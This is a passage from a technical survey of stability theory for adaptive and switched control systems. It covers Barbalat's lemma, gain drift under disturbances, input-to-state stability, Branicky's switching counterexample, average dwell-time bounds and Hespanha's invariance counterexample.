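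x²/2 = x(0)²/2 + ∫ (a + bκ² cos κ) dκ,

with the integral running from k(0) to k. If k kept growing, the right-hand side would eventually become negative, whatever the sign of b, and x² cannot be negative. So k stays bounded and x → 0. The controller tries both signs with increasing force until one works, which can produce very large swings on the way.

### Following a moving target: Barbalat's lemma

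Most machines have to follow a command that changes with time. The command then enters the law of motion, and the invariance principle for fixed laws no longer applies. Model reference adaptive control handles this case by giving the machine a model to imitate. For the one-variable machine, let the model be ẋₘ = −xₘ + r(t), where r is a bounded command, and let e = x − xₘ be the tracking error. The controller is

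u = −kx + r,  k̇ = γex.

With the gain k* = a + 1 the machine would behave exactly like the model. The error obeys ė = −e − (k − k*)x, and V = e²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ) gives V̇ = −e². So e, k and x are bounded, and the integral of e² over all time is at most V(0).

A finite integral does not guarantee that e approaches zero. A function could have a spike of height 1 and width 1/n² at every positive whole number n, and be zero elsewhere. Its integral is finite, but the spikes never stop. By Barbalat's lemma, f(t) → 0 as t → ∞ if f is uniformly continuous and its integral from 0 to t approaches a finite limit. Uniform continuity rules out the narrowing spikes because it means that one bound on how fast f can change holds at all times. A bounded derivative is enough to guarantee uniform continuity.

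To prove the lemma, suppose f does not tend to zero. Then for some ε > 0 there are arbitrarily late times at which |f| ≥ ε. Because f is uniformly continuous, it keeps its sign and |f| stays above ε/2 for some fixed time δ after each of them. The integral therefore changes by at least εδ/2 over arbitrarily late intervals, so it cannot converge.

In the tracking problem, e² has the bounded derivative 2eė, so e → 0. LaSalle used the same reasoning for the spring with growing damping. The lemma shows only that V̇ tends to zero and has no counterpart to the set M, so any conclusion about k needs a further argument. Annaswamy and Fradkov give the version for a linear system with many state variables, all measured. In that version, V̇ = −eᵀQe with Q positive definite, and the tracking error again tends to zero, but the parameters may not reach their true values.

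### When the parameters reach their true values

In the one-variable problem, whether k converges to k* depends on the command r. The derivative ė is uniformly continuous and its integral converges because e does, so applying the lemma again gives ė → 0. The error equation then gives (k − k*)x → 0. If r is constantly 1, x tends to 1, so k must tend to k* = a + 1 and the controller has learned a. If r is zero, x tends to 0 and k may converge to a wrong value.

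The general condition is persistency of excitation. Let φ(t) be the vector of signals that multiply the parameter errors. It is persistently exciting if there are constants T > 0 and α > 0 such that

∫ φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ ds ≥ αI

over every time window of length T, where I is the identity matrix. In other words, within each window φ must point in every direction to at least some fixed degree. A constant signal is enough for one parameter. Suppose the controller also has to learn how strongly to apply the command, so that φ is made of x and r. If r is constant, both signals settle down, φ keeps pointing the same way, and errors in the two parameters can cancel each other forever. A sinusoidal r works, because x lags behind r and φ sweeps through both directions.

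The condition is a form of observability, with the tracking error as output and the parameter errors as the hidden part of the state. If x stays at a constant c in the one-parameter problem, the errors obey a linear law with

A = [−1 −c; γc 0],  C = [1 0].

The rows C and CA have determinant −c, so the pair is observable exactly when c ≠ 0.

A controller may therefore need to disturb the machine deliberately to learn, but its commands must also keep the machine steady. Feldbaum described this conflict in 1960 as dual control. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare it to the trade-off between exploration and exploitation in machine learning.

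### A constant disturbance makes the gain drift

Return to the first example and add a constant disturbance d:

ẋ = (a − k)x + d,  k̇ = γx².

If k stayed bounded, the integral of x² would be finite, and x would tend to zero by Barbalat's lemma. But then ẋ would tend to d, so x could not stay near zero. Therefore k grows without bound for every nonzero d.

The growth is slow. Once k is well above a, x stays close to d/(k − a). Substituting this into the learning rule gives

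k̇ ≈ γd²/(k − a)²,  so (k − a)³ ≈ 3γd²t.

With γ = 1, the gain takes about 33,000 time units to rise 10 above a when d = 0.1, and 3.3 million when d = 0.01. Meanwhile x shrinks toward zero, so the controller appears to keep improving to an engineer who watches only the output.

A high gain does no harm in this model, but it can make a real machine unstable, because real machines have motor lags, flexible parts and delays that the model leaves out. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) based a general criticism of adaptive control on this fact in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. The stability proofs of the time assumed that the designer knew the machine's relative degree, roughly the number of times one must differentiate the output before the command appears, but unmodelled fast dynamics make the designer's value wrong.

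Their main test machine had the transfer function

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229),

where s stands for differentiation in time. The adaptive controller assumed that only the first factor existed. With that factor alone, feedback with any positive gain k is stable. With both factors, the closed loop has the characteristic polynomial

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k,

and for positive k it is stable only if 31 × 259 > 229 + 458k, which means k below about 17. The simulations started at 0.65.

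With a command of zero and a constant disturbance of 3.0 on the measured output, the output settled and stayed steady for a long time, but the gain kept drifting until the loop became unstable. A sinusoidal disturbance of amplitude 0.5 at 8 radians per second, with a constant command, had the same effect. The frequency hardly matters, because the learning rule multiplies two signals that both contain the disturbance. Their product has a constant part, which the controller adds up indefinitely.

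Rohrs and colleagues found that the loop could fail faster with an input at 16.1 radians per second. The machine's response lags by half a cycle there, so corrections reinforce the error. Either a disturbance or a command at that frequency destabilised the loop, but a slightly larger command at 8 radians per second did not.

In the drift runs, the time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output, as in the formula above. Filtering the disturbance would therefore only postpone the failure, and a test that ended before then would have appeared successful. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the published algorithms were suitable only where engineers could guarantee stable control by other means, such as by switching to a backup controller already known to be stable.

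### Replies and repairs

In a commentary printed directly after the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, Karl Johan Åström accepted the simulations but explained the drift differently. The controller adjusted two parameters, while a constant command carries enough information to determine only one. The parameters could therefore lie anywhere along a curve, and disturbances pushed them along it. Åström's remedy was a sinusoidal command, slow enough for the model to be accurate and large enough to outweigh the disturbance. If the designer cannot choose the command, the controller can monitor the excitation and, when it is too low, either add a probing signal or stop adapting. Åström compared this to the common-sense rule of not fitting a model to bad data.

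Rohrs and colleagues agreed that excitation can help, since it makes the error converge exponentially and so leaves some tolerance for disturbances, but they warned that this tolerance may be extremely small. They also pointed out that the inputs which caused the failures were exciting by the usual measure. Both sides therefore agreed that the excitation has to be strong at low frequencies.

Other researchers changed the learning rule. One repair adds leakage, a term that pulls the gain back:

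k̇ = γx² − λk,  λ > 0.

With k* = a + 1 and the same V as before, the disturbed loop satisfies

V̇ ≤ −x²/2 − λ(k − k*)²/(2γ) + d²/2 + λk*²/(2γ).

The derivative of V now includes a negative term for the error in k, so V falls whenever the state is far from (0, k*), and a bounded disturbance can no longer cause unlimited drift. For a = γ = 1, λ = 0.01 and d = 0.1, the gain can rest at about 1.75. But leakage also pulls the learned gain back toward zero, so even without a disturbance, x settles at ±0.1 instead of zero, with k at 1.

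A dead zone switches learning off while |x| is below a chosen threshold, which has a similar drawback. Projection stops the gain at a fixed limit and preserves exact convergence, but the designer must know in advance a limit high enough to stabilise the machine and low enough not to excite its unmodelled dynamics.

According to an MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, researchers laid the foundations of robust adaptive control in the early 1980s, but these repairs left practically meaningful stability margins an open problem. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, uses a form of projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear systems whose full state the controller can measure.

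Researchers began using neural networks in adaptive controllers in the early 1990s, and these controllers have the same problem. The network's weights take the place of k. A network of fixed size usually cannot match the machine exactly, and the remaining mismatch acts on the loop like d, so the weights can drift.

### Input-to-state stability

Disturbances can also defeat a controller that doesn't learn. Write the closed loop as ẋ = f(x, u), where u now stands for an outside input, such as a disturbance, a sensor error or an error in the command. If a linear system is asymptotically stable without input, every bounded input keeps its state bounded. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, shows that this fails for the nonlinear system

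ẋ = −x + (x² + 1)u.

Without input, every trajectory converges to zero. But the constant input u = 1 sends the state to infinity in finite time. Even the input u = 1/√(2t + 2), which decays to zero, produces the unbounded solution x = √(2t + 2) from x(0) = √2.

This closed loop comes from a common design method. The machine is ẋ = x + (x² + 1)u, and the controller cancels the nonlinearity with the command −2x/(x² + 1). Adding −x to that command changes the disturbed loop to

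ẋ = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)u.

For any bounded u, the cubic term dominates when x is large, so the state stays bounded. Both controllers make the undisturbed machine converge from every starting state, so a proof that leaves out disturbances does not show the difference between them.

Sontag introduced input-to-state stability (ISS) in 1989 to make this distinction precise. The definition uses functions as bounds. A function ρ of a non-negative number belongs to class K if it is continuous, strictly increasing and zero at zero, and to class K∞ if it also grows without limit. A function β(r, t) belongs to class KL if it is continuous, belongs to class K in r, and decreases to zero as t → ∞. The system is ISS if there are β in class KL and ρ in class K such that

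|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + ρ(sup |u|)

for every starting state, every bounded input and every t ≥ 0. The two terms are the fading effect of the start and the effect of the largest input.

Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, derives this from the linear case. A stable linear system satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ c|x(0)|e^(−λt) + c sup |u|

for some constants c and λ. A nonlinear change of variables, applied to the state and the input, turns the constants into nonlinear functions and produces the ISS estimate. The definition requires only that ρ exists. How large it is remains a separate question.

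As t → ∞, the estimate implies that the state eventually comes within ρ(sup |u|) of the origin, or arbitrarily close to that distance. This is the asymptotic gain property. Sontag and Yuan Wang proved a converse in 1996, showing that a system is ISS if it has an asymptotic gain and is stable without input. Mironchenko (2024) stresses that the asymptotic gain property does not bound how long convergence takes, whereas ISS does.

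### Proving ISS with a Lyapunov function

An ISS-Lyapunov function is a smooth function V that is zero at the origin, positive elsewhere, unbounded in every direction, and satisfies

V̇ ≤ −α(|x|) + σ(|u|)

for some α and σ in class K∞. Sontag and Wang proved in 1995 that a system is ISS if and only if it has such a function. When u = 0 the inequality reduces to the condition for a strict Lyapunov function. The function W for the damped pendulum satisfied a local inequality of this kind.

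To prove ISS using V, suppose |u| never exceeds U. Whenever α(|x|) ≥ 2σ(U), the inequality gives V̇ ≤ −α(|x|)/2. V therefore falls until the state reaches a neighbourhood of the origin whose size depends only on U.

Proving that every ISS system has an ISS-Lyapunov function is harder than proving the converse. An ISS system still converges when the input is small enough relative to the state, so there is a class K∞ function η for which the origin is asymptotically stable under every input u = η(|x|)d with |d| ≤ 1. A converse theorem of the kind Massera and Kurzweil proved, extended to a family of systems, gives a single smooth V that decreases for all of these inputs. A small modification turns V into an ISS-Lyapunov function.

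The system ẋ = −x³ + u shows how much error an ISS controller may let through. With V = x²/2,

V̇ = −x⁴ + xu ≤ −x⁴/2 whenever |x| ≥ (2|u|)^(1/3).

For an error of 0.001 this threshold is about 0.13, so the proof permits a residual more than a hundred times as large as the error. Most of that residual can actually occur, since a constant error of 0.001 holds the state at exactly 0.1. The linear system ẋ = −x + u is also ISS, but the same error leaves a residual of only 0.001. Keeping the cubic system within 0.01 of its target would require an error below one millionth. The cubic system has the smaller residual when the error is 1,000, staying near 10 while the linear system stays near 1,000.

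ISS also allows engineers to prove things about a system one part at a time. Mironchenko gives an example of two parts that are each stable alone but fail together:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₂x₁²,  ẋ₂ = −x₂.

x₂ can represent an estimation error that fades exponentially. The product z = x₁x₂ obeys ż = z² − 2z, so if it starts above 2, x₁ reaches infinity before the error has faded. This cannot happen if the first part is ISS with x₂ as its input. In general, a chain of ISS systems, each feeding the next, is ISS. One proves this by rescaling their Lyapunov functions so that the decrease in one outweighs the increase it causes in the next, then adding them.

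A digital controller can use the same inequality to determine when to update its command. Between updates it works from an old measurement, which differs from the true state by an error e. Suppose the closed loop satisfies V̇ ≤ −α(|x|) + ξ(|e|), where ξ also belongs to class K. If the controller takes a new measurement as soon as ξ(|e|) reaches α(|x|)/2, then V̇ ≤ −α(|x|)/2 at all times and the state converges. Mironchenko credits this scheme to Tabuada (2007), who also proved that, under mild smoothness conditions, there is a minimum time between updates. Researchers have since extended ISS proofs to switched systems and neural-network controllers.

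### Integral input-to-state stability

Some useful systems fail to be ISS because a large enough constant input overwhelms them. Consider

ẋ = −x + xu.

Without input, x decays like e^(−t). With the constant input u = 2, the equation becomes ẋ = x and the state grows exponentially, so the system is not input-to-state stable (ISS). An error in a controller's gain could act as this kind of input, because it multiplies the state.

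A short burst does much less damage. The solution is x(0)e^(−t) multiplied by the exponential of the integral of u, which gives

ln(1 + |x(t)|) ≤ ln(1 + |x(0)|e^(−t)) + ∫₀ᵗ |u(s)| ds.

If the integral of |u| over all time is finite, the state stays bounded and converges to zero, however high the input's peaks. This is an example of integral input-to-state stability (iISS). The general definition requires functions μ and σ in class K∞ and β in class KL with

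μ(|x(t)|) ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + ∫₀ᵗ σ(|u(s)|) ds.

The Lyapunov condition for iISS looks almost the same as the one for ISS:

V̇ ≤ −α(|x|) + σ(|u|).

The difference is that α need only be continuous, zero at zero and positive elsewhere. It may level off as the state grows. In the example, V = ln(1 + x²) gives

V̇ ≤ −2x²/(1 + x²) + 2|u|.

The first term never removes more than 2 units per unit of time, so a persistent input can outweigh it. Every ISS system is also iISS, because a function in class K∞ meets the weaker condition that iISS places on α.

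Sontag gives another example, ẋ = −arctan x + u, which resembles a machine whose motor has limited force. The system is iISS, but its restoring term is always smaller than π/2, so a constant push of π/2 drives the state to infinity. If an error never goes away, the integral in the iISS bound keeps growing and the bound eventually becomes too loose to be useful. A controller with a permanent error therefore needs ISS, or a separate argument for errors below some limit.

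### A LaSalle-type theorem for disturbed systems

Both Lyapunov conditions require V to fall at every state away from the origin when there is no input. Mechanical energy usually fails this test, as it did for the pendulum. In 2000 David Angeli, Sontag and Wang proved a theorem that accepts such a function. It requires a continuous output h(x), with h(0) = 0, that meets two conditions:

- some smooth V, positive away from the origin and unbounded in every direction, satisfies V̇ ≤ −α(|h(x)|) + σ(|u|), where α is continuous, zero at zero and positive elsewhere, and σ is in class K∞;
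- if the input is zero and h(x(t)) = 0 at all times, then x(t) → 0.

If a system has an output for which it satisfies a dissipation inequality and is weakly zero-detectable, it is integral input-to-state stable (iISS). Conversely, every iISS system has such an output.

The second condition replaces the step of finding M in LaSalle's principle. When u = 0, V never rises, and V̇ can vanish only where h = 0. As in LaSalle's proof, V has a constant value c on the limit set of any trajectory, and trajectories that start in the limit set stay there. So h = 0 along these trajectories, and by weak zero-detectability they converge to the origin, where V = 0. Therefore c = 0, and the original trajectory also converges to the origin. When there is an input, the dissipation inequality limits the total increase in V to the integral of σ(|u|).

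Weak zero-detectability is easier to satisfy than observability because it concerns only trajectories along which the output is exactly zero forever. The output need not determine the state, and an output close to zero need not mean that the state is small.

Sontag applies the theorem to a robot arm that rotates through an angle θ and extends to a length r. Springs and dampers, implemented in software, pull it toward a target position. In simplified notation, with q = (θ, r) and the target signals as the input u, the energy satisfies

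V̇ ≤ −c₁|q̇|² + c₂|u|²

for positive constants c₁ and c₂. The output is the velocity q̇. If it stays at zero and u = 0, the accelerations are zero too, so the spring forces must vanish, and that happens only at q = 0. The arm is therefore iISS. It is not ISS: some bounded, moving targets cause a nonlinear resonance that makes the motion grow without limit. So a dissipation inequality with only weak zero-detectability cannot guarantee ISS in general.

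The adaptive loop ẋ = (a − k)x + d, k̇ = γx² satisfies the first condition and fails the second. With k* = a + 1,

V̇ = −x² + xd ≤ −x²/2 + d²/2,

which is a dissipation inequality with output x. But if x and d stay at zero, k can remain at any value, so the output does not detect an error in the gain. Integrating the inequality still gives a limit on the drift:

(k − k*)²/(2γ) ≤ V(0) + ½∫₀ᵗ d² ds.

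A disturbance whose square has a finite integral can change the gain by only a finite amount, but under a constant disturbance both the integral and the gain grow without bound.

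## 1990s: Why switching can destabilise stable systems

The adaptive controllers described so far adjust their gains smoothly. Many other controllers change abruptly, so the closed loop follows one law of motion for a while and then another. Such a loop can diverge even when it would converge under each law alone. In the 1990s control theorists worked out conditions that rule this out.

### Modes and switching signals

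A switched system has the form

ẋ = f_σ(t)(x),

where f₁, …, f_N is a family of laws of motion, called modes. The switching signal σ is a piecewise constant function of time that picks the active mode. The state itself does not jump at a switch. Liberzon and Morse (1999), in *Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems*, divided the subject into three problems: stability under every switching sequence, stability under certain useful classes of sequences, and the construction of sequences that stabilise.

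*Stability of bimodal planar linear switched systems* (2021) distinguishes time-dependent switching, where σ follows a timetable or outside events, from state-dependent switching, where the state space is split into regions with one active mode in each. The switching rule can also have memory, as in the thermostat example that Heemels, De Schutter and colleagues (2010) give in *Stability analysis and controller synthesis for hybrid dynamical systems*. The temperature obeys Ṫ = 30 − T with the heating on and Ṫ = 10 − T with it off, and the thermostat turns the heating off at 21 degrees and on at 19. Between those temperatures, the mode depends on which threshold the room reached last.

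Each half of the thermostat's cycle lasts ln(11/9), or about 0.2 time units. If both thresholds were 20 degrees, each mode would push the temperature back to the threshold and the heating would have to switch infinitely fast. Heemels and colleagues warn that stability proofs need special care in such cases. The thermostat's modes settle at 30 and 10 degrees, so they have no common equilibrium, and the temperature stays in a forward invariant band without ever coming to rest. The theorems below assume that every mode has its equilibrium at the origin.

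### Which learned controllers switch

A policy that chooses among discrete actions, such as firing a thruster left or right, produces state-dependent switching. Even if the network's score for each action varies continuously with the state, the command jumps wherever the highest-scoring action changes. Replacing a network's weights during operation produces time-dependent switching, with one mode for each set of weights. Fallback logic, which hands control to a trusted backup controller when the learned one seems to be failing, usually depends on the state and often has memory like the thermostat's.

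A network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the larger of zero and their input, also gives a piecewise control law. Its output is linear on each of many regions but continuous where the regions meet. If the machine's own dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, so is the closed loop, and LaSalle's invariance principle applies without change.

Such a loop can still be unstable even though it is continuous. In *Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems*, Carmona, Freire and colleagues (2005) studied two stable linear laws that agree on a plane through the origin, each governing one side of it. With two state variables, where the boundary is a line, such a system always converges, but with three it can diverge. The two laws draw the state towards different planes as it spirals inwards, and after one full turn the state can be farther from the origin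 than when it started. An engineer who checks a ReLU controller one region at a time could miss this instability.

### Two stable modes that diverge together

The standard example comes from Michael Branicky, then a doctoral student at MIT. Heemels and colleagues give it with the matrices

A₁ = [−1 10; −100 −1],  A₂ = [−1 100; −10 −1].

A₁ and A₂ both have eigenvalues −1 ± 31.6i, so in either mode alone the state spirals into the origin. The switching rule uses A₁ when x₁x₂ ≤ 0 and A₂ otherwise, so the mode changes each time the state crosses an axis.

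Start at (1, 0). The state moves clockwise into the quadrant where x₁ > 0 and x₂ < 0, and A₁ is active. Write x = e^(−t)y to separate the decay from the rotation. Then

ẏ₁ = 10y₂,  ẏ₂ = −100y₁,

and 10y₁² + y₂² stays constant, so y follows an ellipse that is √10 times as tall as it is wide. It starts at the end of the short axis and reaches the end of the long axis at (0, −√10). The quarter-turn takes π/(2√1000), or about 0.05 time units, in which the factor e^(−t) falls only to 0.95. The norm of the state therefore grows by

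√10 × 0.95 ≈ 3.0.

The system now switches to A₂. Its ellipses are wide instead of tall, so the state is again at the end of a short axis, and the next quarter-turn also multiplies the norm by 3.0. A full turn multiplies it by about 82. Five turns, which take just under one time unit, multiply it by 3.7 billion.

The same two modes can form a stable system under other switching rules. *Studies in Hybrid Systems*, Branicky's doctoral thesis (1995), uses these matrices divided by ten and reports that exchanging the roles of the two modes makes the system asymptotically stable. Each quarter-turn then takes the state from a long axis to a short one, and its norm shrinks to 0.3 of its previous value. Using a different mode on each side of any line through the origin also makes the system asymptotically stable. Each mode then runs for exactly half a turn, which returns the state to the line on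 the opposite side of the origin, at 0.91 times its previous distance from the origin.

### One Lyapunov function for all modes

A common Lyapunov function is a single V that is a strict Lyapunov function for every mode. V then decreases whichever mode is active, so the proof does not depend on the switching signal. If V also grows without bound in every direction, all trajectories converge to the origin under arbitrary switching, with a bound that does not depend on the signal. Switching can destabilise Branicky's two modes, so they have no common Lyapunov function. Heemels and colleagues also cite a converse from 2000, which states that a common Lyapunov function exists if the modes are locally Lipschitz and such a uniform bound holds.

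A damped pendulum whose controller switches the damping gain b between 1 and 2 has two modes that share a Lyapunov function. The earlier strict function W, the energy plus ½ω sin θ, does not contain b, and its condition ε < b/(1 + b²/4) holds at ε = ½ for both gains. W therefore decreases in both modes away from rest, and the pendulum converges to the bottom from any sublevel set of W inside |θ| < π, however often the controller changes the gain. The same W works for any finite collection of gains between 0.6 and 7.4.

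Checking the modes and a range of switching patterns cannot replace finding a common Lyapunov function. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) explains that stability under arbitrary switching requires every fixed weighted average of the modes to be stable, but that this condition is not sufficient. Branicky's pair meets it, because every average of A₁ and A₂ also has eigenvalues with real part −1. The paper's title states a stronger result, that a system stable under every periodic switching law may still not be stable under some other signal.

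For linear modes, an engineer can use a solver to search for a common quadratic Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx, where a single positive definite P makes AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ negative definite for every i. Such a function guarantees stability under every switching signal, but a given controller produces only some of those signals. The closed loop may therefore be stable even if no common function exists, as Branicky's modes are when they switch on a single line.

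### One Lyapunov function for each mode

Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, gave each mode its own function Vᵢ and added a condition at the switching times. The later thesis states the condition this way:

- while mode i is active, Vᵢ does not rise;
- each time mode i becomes active again, Vᵢ is no higher than it was the last time mode i became active.

Vᵢ may rise while another mode is active, as long as it has come back down by the time mode i becomes active again. The origin is then stable if there are finitely many modes and finitely many switches in any finite time.

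The proof for two modes extends Lyapunov's argument. Given a radius R, we choose r < R so that within distance r of the origin both functions are below their minimum values on the sphere of radius R. We then choose ρ < r so that within distance ρ both functions are below their minimum values on the sphere of radius r. A trajectory that starts within ρ stays within r until the first switch, so when the second mode begins, its function is too low for the state to reach radius R. The condition keeps the function that low each time the system returns to the second mode. The same holds for the first mode, so the state never reaches R.

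For the two matrices above, suitable functions are

V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂²,  V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂²,

which satisfy V̇₁ = −2V₁ in mode 1 and V̇₂ = −2V₂ in mode 2. Under the rule that switches on both axes, mode 1 returns after half a turn. The norm has grown ninefold by then, so V₁ is about 82 times its previous starting value and the condition fails. Under the rule with one line, mode 1 returns after a full turn with V₁ at 0.67 of its previous starting value, and the condition holds.

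These conditions guarantee stability but not convergence. In *An Extension of LaSalle's Invariance Principle for Switched Systems*, Mancilla-Aguilar and García cover both, using a slightly stricter condition that compares Vᵢ at each return to mode i with its value when that mode last ended. Under this condition, the system is stable if each Vᵢ does not rise in its own mode, and also asymptotically stable if each Vᵢ falls strictly. Branicky found a related error in a 1991 theorem by Peleties and DeCarlo, whose proof of asymptotic stability established convergence but omitted stability.

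The condition at the switching times concerns states on the trajectory, which an engineer usually cannot compute in advance. The condition is easy to check when the modes are linear and switch on a line through the origin, because the geometry is simple. For a neural policy with irregular switching boundaries, checking it may be as hard as solving the equations of motion.

### Average dwell time

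Limiting how often the system switches avoids this difficulty. If every mode is stable and stays active long enough, its decay outweighs whatever the switch added. A dwell time is a lower bound on the time between consecutive switches. In December 1999 Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, relaxed it to a bound on the number of switches N(s, t) between any times s and t:

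N(s, t) ≤ N₀ + (t − s)/τ.

Here τ is the average dwell time and N₀, the chatter bound, allows occasional bursts of fast switching. Hespanha and Morse proved that for any closed and bounded set of stable matrices, a large enough τ guarantees exponential convergence, whatever the value of N₀.

An explicit bound on τ follows from two inequalities. Suppose there are constants λ > 0 and μ ≥ 1 such that

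V̇_p ≤ −λV_p while mode p is active, and V_p(x) ≤ μV_q(x) for all modes p, q and all states x.

Let v(t) be the value of the active mode's function at time t. Between switches, v decays at least as fast as e^(−λt). At a switch from q to p, the state does not change but the function does, so v can jump by a factor of at most μ. After N switches,

v(t) ≤ μ^N e^(−λt) v(0).

Substituting N ≤ N₀ + t/τ and writing μ as e^(ln μ) gives

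v(t) ≤ μ^(N₀) e^(−(λ − ln μ/τ)t) v(0).

The exponent is negative exactly when

τ > ln μ/λ.

If all the functions also lie between two fixed class K∞ functions of |x|, the state converges to the origin and the origin is stable. For μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 per second, the bound is (ln 4)/0.5, or about 2.8 seconds. With μ = 1, the functions are all equal, so they are a single common Lyapunov function and the switching can be arbitrary.

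A digital controller that updates its command 100 times a second automatically has a dwell time of 0.01 seconds, which is far too short for this example. A discrete-action policy would need an extra rule to slow its switching.

Because of the factor μ^(N₀), the bound allows v to rise to 64 times its starting value before it falls when μ = 4 and N₀ = 3. The loop still converges, but a proof that it stays in a safe set must account for that rise, so the proof requires values for both N₀ and τ.

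The bound is nearly tight for Branicky's modes. With the functions V₁ and V₂ above, λ = 2 and μ = 10, so τ must exceed 1.151 time units. Suppose the state starts at the end of a short axis of the first mode's elliptical level curve, and each mode runs for 23 quarter-turns, or 1.142 time units. Every switch then multiplies v by the full factor of 10, and the decay between switches multiplies it by 0.1018. The product is 1.018, so the state diverges slowly at a dwell time less than one per cent below the bound.

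For most systems the bound depends heavily on the choice of functions. In *Minimum Average Dwell-Time Computations via Continuous Piecewise Quadratic Lyapunov Functions*, Andersen and Hafstein (2026) search for functions that make ln μ/λ small. They divide the state space into cones, let each function be a different quadratic on each cone, and turn the inequalities into a linear program for each trial pair of λ and μ. They tested 6,175 switched systems built from 20 planar linear modes. In 672 of these, the method found a common Lyapunov function where piecewise linear functions had failed at every resolution tried. Those systems need no limit on switching, although the piecewise linear method would have imposed one.

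A dwell time that guarantees stability when every interval between switches is at least that long may fail when only the average interval is. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives a counterexample. The bound ln μ/λ is safe in both cases because its derivation uses only the number of switches. A minimum time between switches found by simulation is not guaranteed to be safe if the controller later switches in bursts.

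Kundu, Chatterjee and Liberzon (2015) observe in *Generalized Switching Signals for Input-to-State Stability of Switched Systems* that the inequality V_p ≤ μV_q is a standard assumption. Hespanha and Morse caution that it may exclude some nonlinear systems. For example, if V₁ = x² and V₂ = x⁴, no constant μ works both near the origin and far from it. Replacing V₂ with its square root solves the problem in this case but halves the function's decay rate. A similar fix may not exist for other pairs of functions.

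Hespanha and Morse had a form of learning controller in mind. A supervisor chooses among m ready-made controllers, each designed for a different model of the machine. It keeps a score for each model, a running total of squared prediction errors that discounts old errors at a rate 2κ, plus a small positive constant. It changes controllers only when some rival's score, multiplied by 1 + h, is no larger than the current one's. This margin h, called hysteresis, guarantees an average dwell time of

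ln(1 + h)/(2κm).

With five controllers, h = 1 and κ = 0.01 per second, that is 6.9 seconds. Hespanha and Morse proved that, for a linear machine that matches one of the models, all signals stay bounded under any bounded noise and disturbance if κ/ln(1 + h) is small enough. Earlier proofs for this kind of supervisor relied on the switching eventually stopping, which noise usually prevents. A forced dwell time is riskier for nonlinear machines, because the state may reach infinity while the supervisor waits to remove a bad controller.

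Every convergence result here assumes that the Lyapunov function strictly decreases in each mode, and the average dwell-time bound also needs a definite decay rate λ. Mechanical energy meets neither condition. For the pendulum whose damping gain switches between 1 and 2, energy is a common weak Lyapunov function, so it proves that the hanging position is stable under any switching. Proving convergence from energy alone requires an invariance principle for switched systems.

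## 2001–2008: Invariance principles for switched systems

A weak Lyapunov function shared by all modes does not prove convergence, even if LaSalle's principle proves it for each mode separately. *Uniform stability of switched linear systems* (Hespanha, 2004) gives an example with two linear modes and a switching signal under which the state settles at about 71 per cent of its starting distance from the origin. Several groups then worked out how regular the switching must be, and what replaces the set M when the system keeps switching between modes.

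### A state that stops short of the origin

Hespanha's modes are ẋ = A₁x and ẋ = A₂x with

A₁ = [0 −1; 1 −2],  A₂ = [0 1; −1 −2].

Both matrices have −1 as a double eigenvalue, so each mode alone is asymptotically stable. With V = |x|², both modes give V̇ = −4x₂², so V never increases. In either mode, if x₂ stays at zero over any time interval, x₁ must also be zero. Each mode is therefore observable through the output 2x₂, and the invariance principle proves convergence for each one.

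The same equations describe an electrical circuit in which x₁ is the voltage across a capacitor, x₂ is the current in a coil with some resistance, and a switch reverses the capacitor's connections. The circuit loses energy only while current flows, and after each reversal the current has to build up again in the other direction. Frequent reversals keep the current small, so the capacitor holds most of its charge.

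The matrix exponentials give the exact motion:

e^(A₁t) = e^(−t)[1+t −t; t 1−t],  e^(A₂t) = e^(−t)[1+t t; −t 1−t].

Start on the horizontal axis at (x₁, 0). After time δ in mode 1 the state is e^(−δ)x₁(1 + δ, δ). Mode 2 then brings x₂ back to zero in time δ/(1 + 2δ). Over the two legs together, x₁ changes by the factor

(1 + 2δ) e^(−δ − δ/(1+2δ)).

For δ = 0.5, the second leg lasts 0.25 time units and the cycle multiplies x₁ by 0.945. If the cycle repeats with the same δ, x₁ shrinks by 5.5 per cent every 0.75 time units and converges to zero.

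Hespanha's signal shortens the legs instead. On cycle k = 1, 2, 3, … it uses δ = 1/k, so the legs last 1/k and 1/(k + 2). (The paper prints these two lengths in the other order, which would not bring the state back to the axis.) The factor on cycle k is

((k + 2)/k) e^(−1/k − 1/(k+2)),

and the product over all cycles is ½e^(3/2 − 2γ), where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. This is about 0.706. The legs add up to an infinite total time, with finitely many switches in any finite time, so x₁ really does settle at 0.706 of its starting value as t → ∞. V levels off at almost exactly half of its starting value.

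The decreases in V shrink too quickly for V to converge to zero. On a cycle with small δ, x₂ reaches only about δx₁, so V falls at a rate of order δ² for a time of about 2δ. The logarithm of the factor by which the cycle multiplies V is therefore close to −(4/3)δ³. The sum of 1/k³ is finite, although the sum of 1/k is not.

Very fast switching between two linear modes approximates their average, here

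½(A₁ + A₂) = [0 0; 0 −2],

which leaves x₁ where it is. LaSalle's proof relied on the limit set being invariant under the closed loop's own law of motion. In this example the limit point is at rest under the average, but under neither of the modes. The damped pendulum that switches between gains of 1 and 2 does not have this problem, since every average of its modes is another damped pendulum.

Balde, Jouan and Naciri later showed in *Stability of uniformly bounded switched systems and Observability* (2012) that, when two stable linear modes share a weak quadratic Lyapunov function, uniform convergence under arbitrary switching is equivalent to an observability property of a smaller system. Hespanha instead restricted the allowed switching signals.

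### Weak and persistent dwell time

In the counterexample, every interval between switches eventually becomes shorter than any fixed length. Two conditions that exclude this are much milder than an ordinary dwell time:

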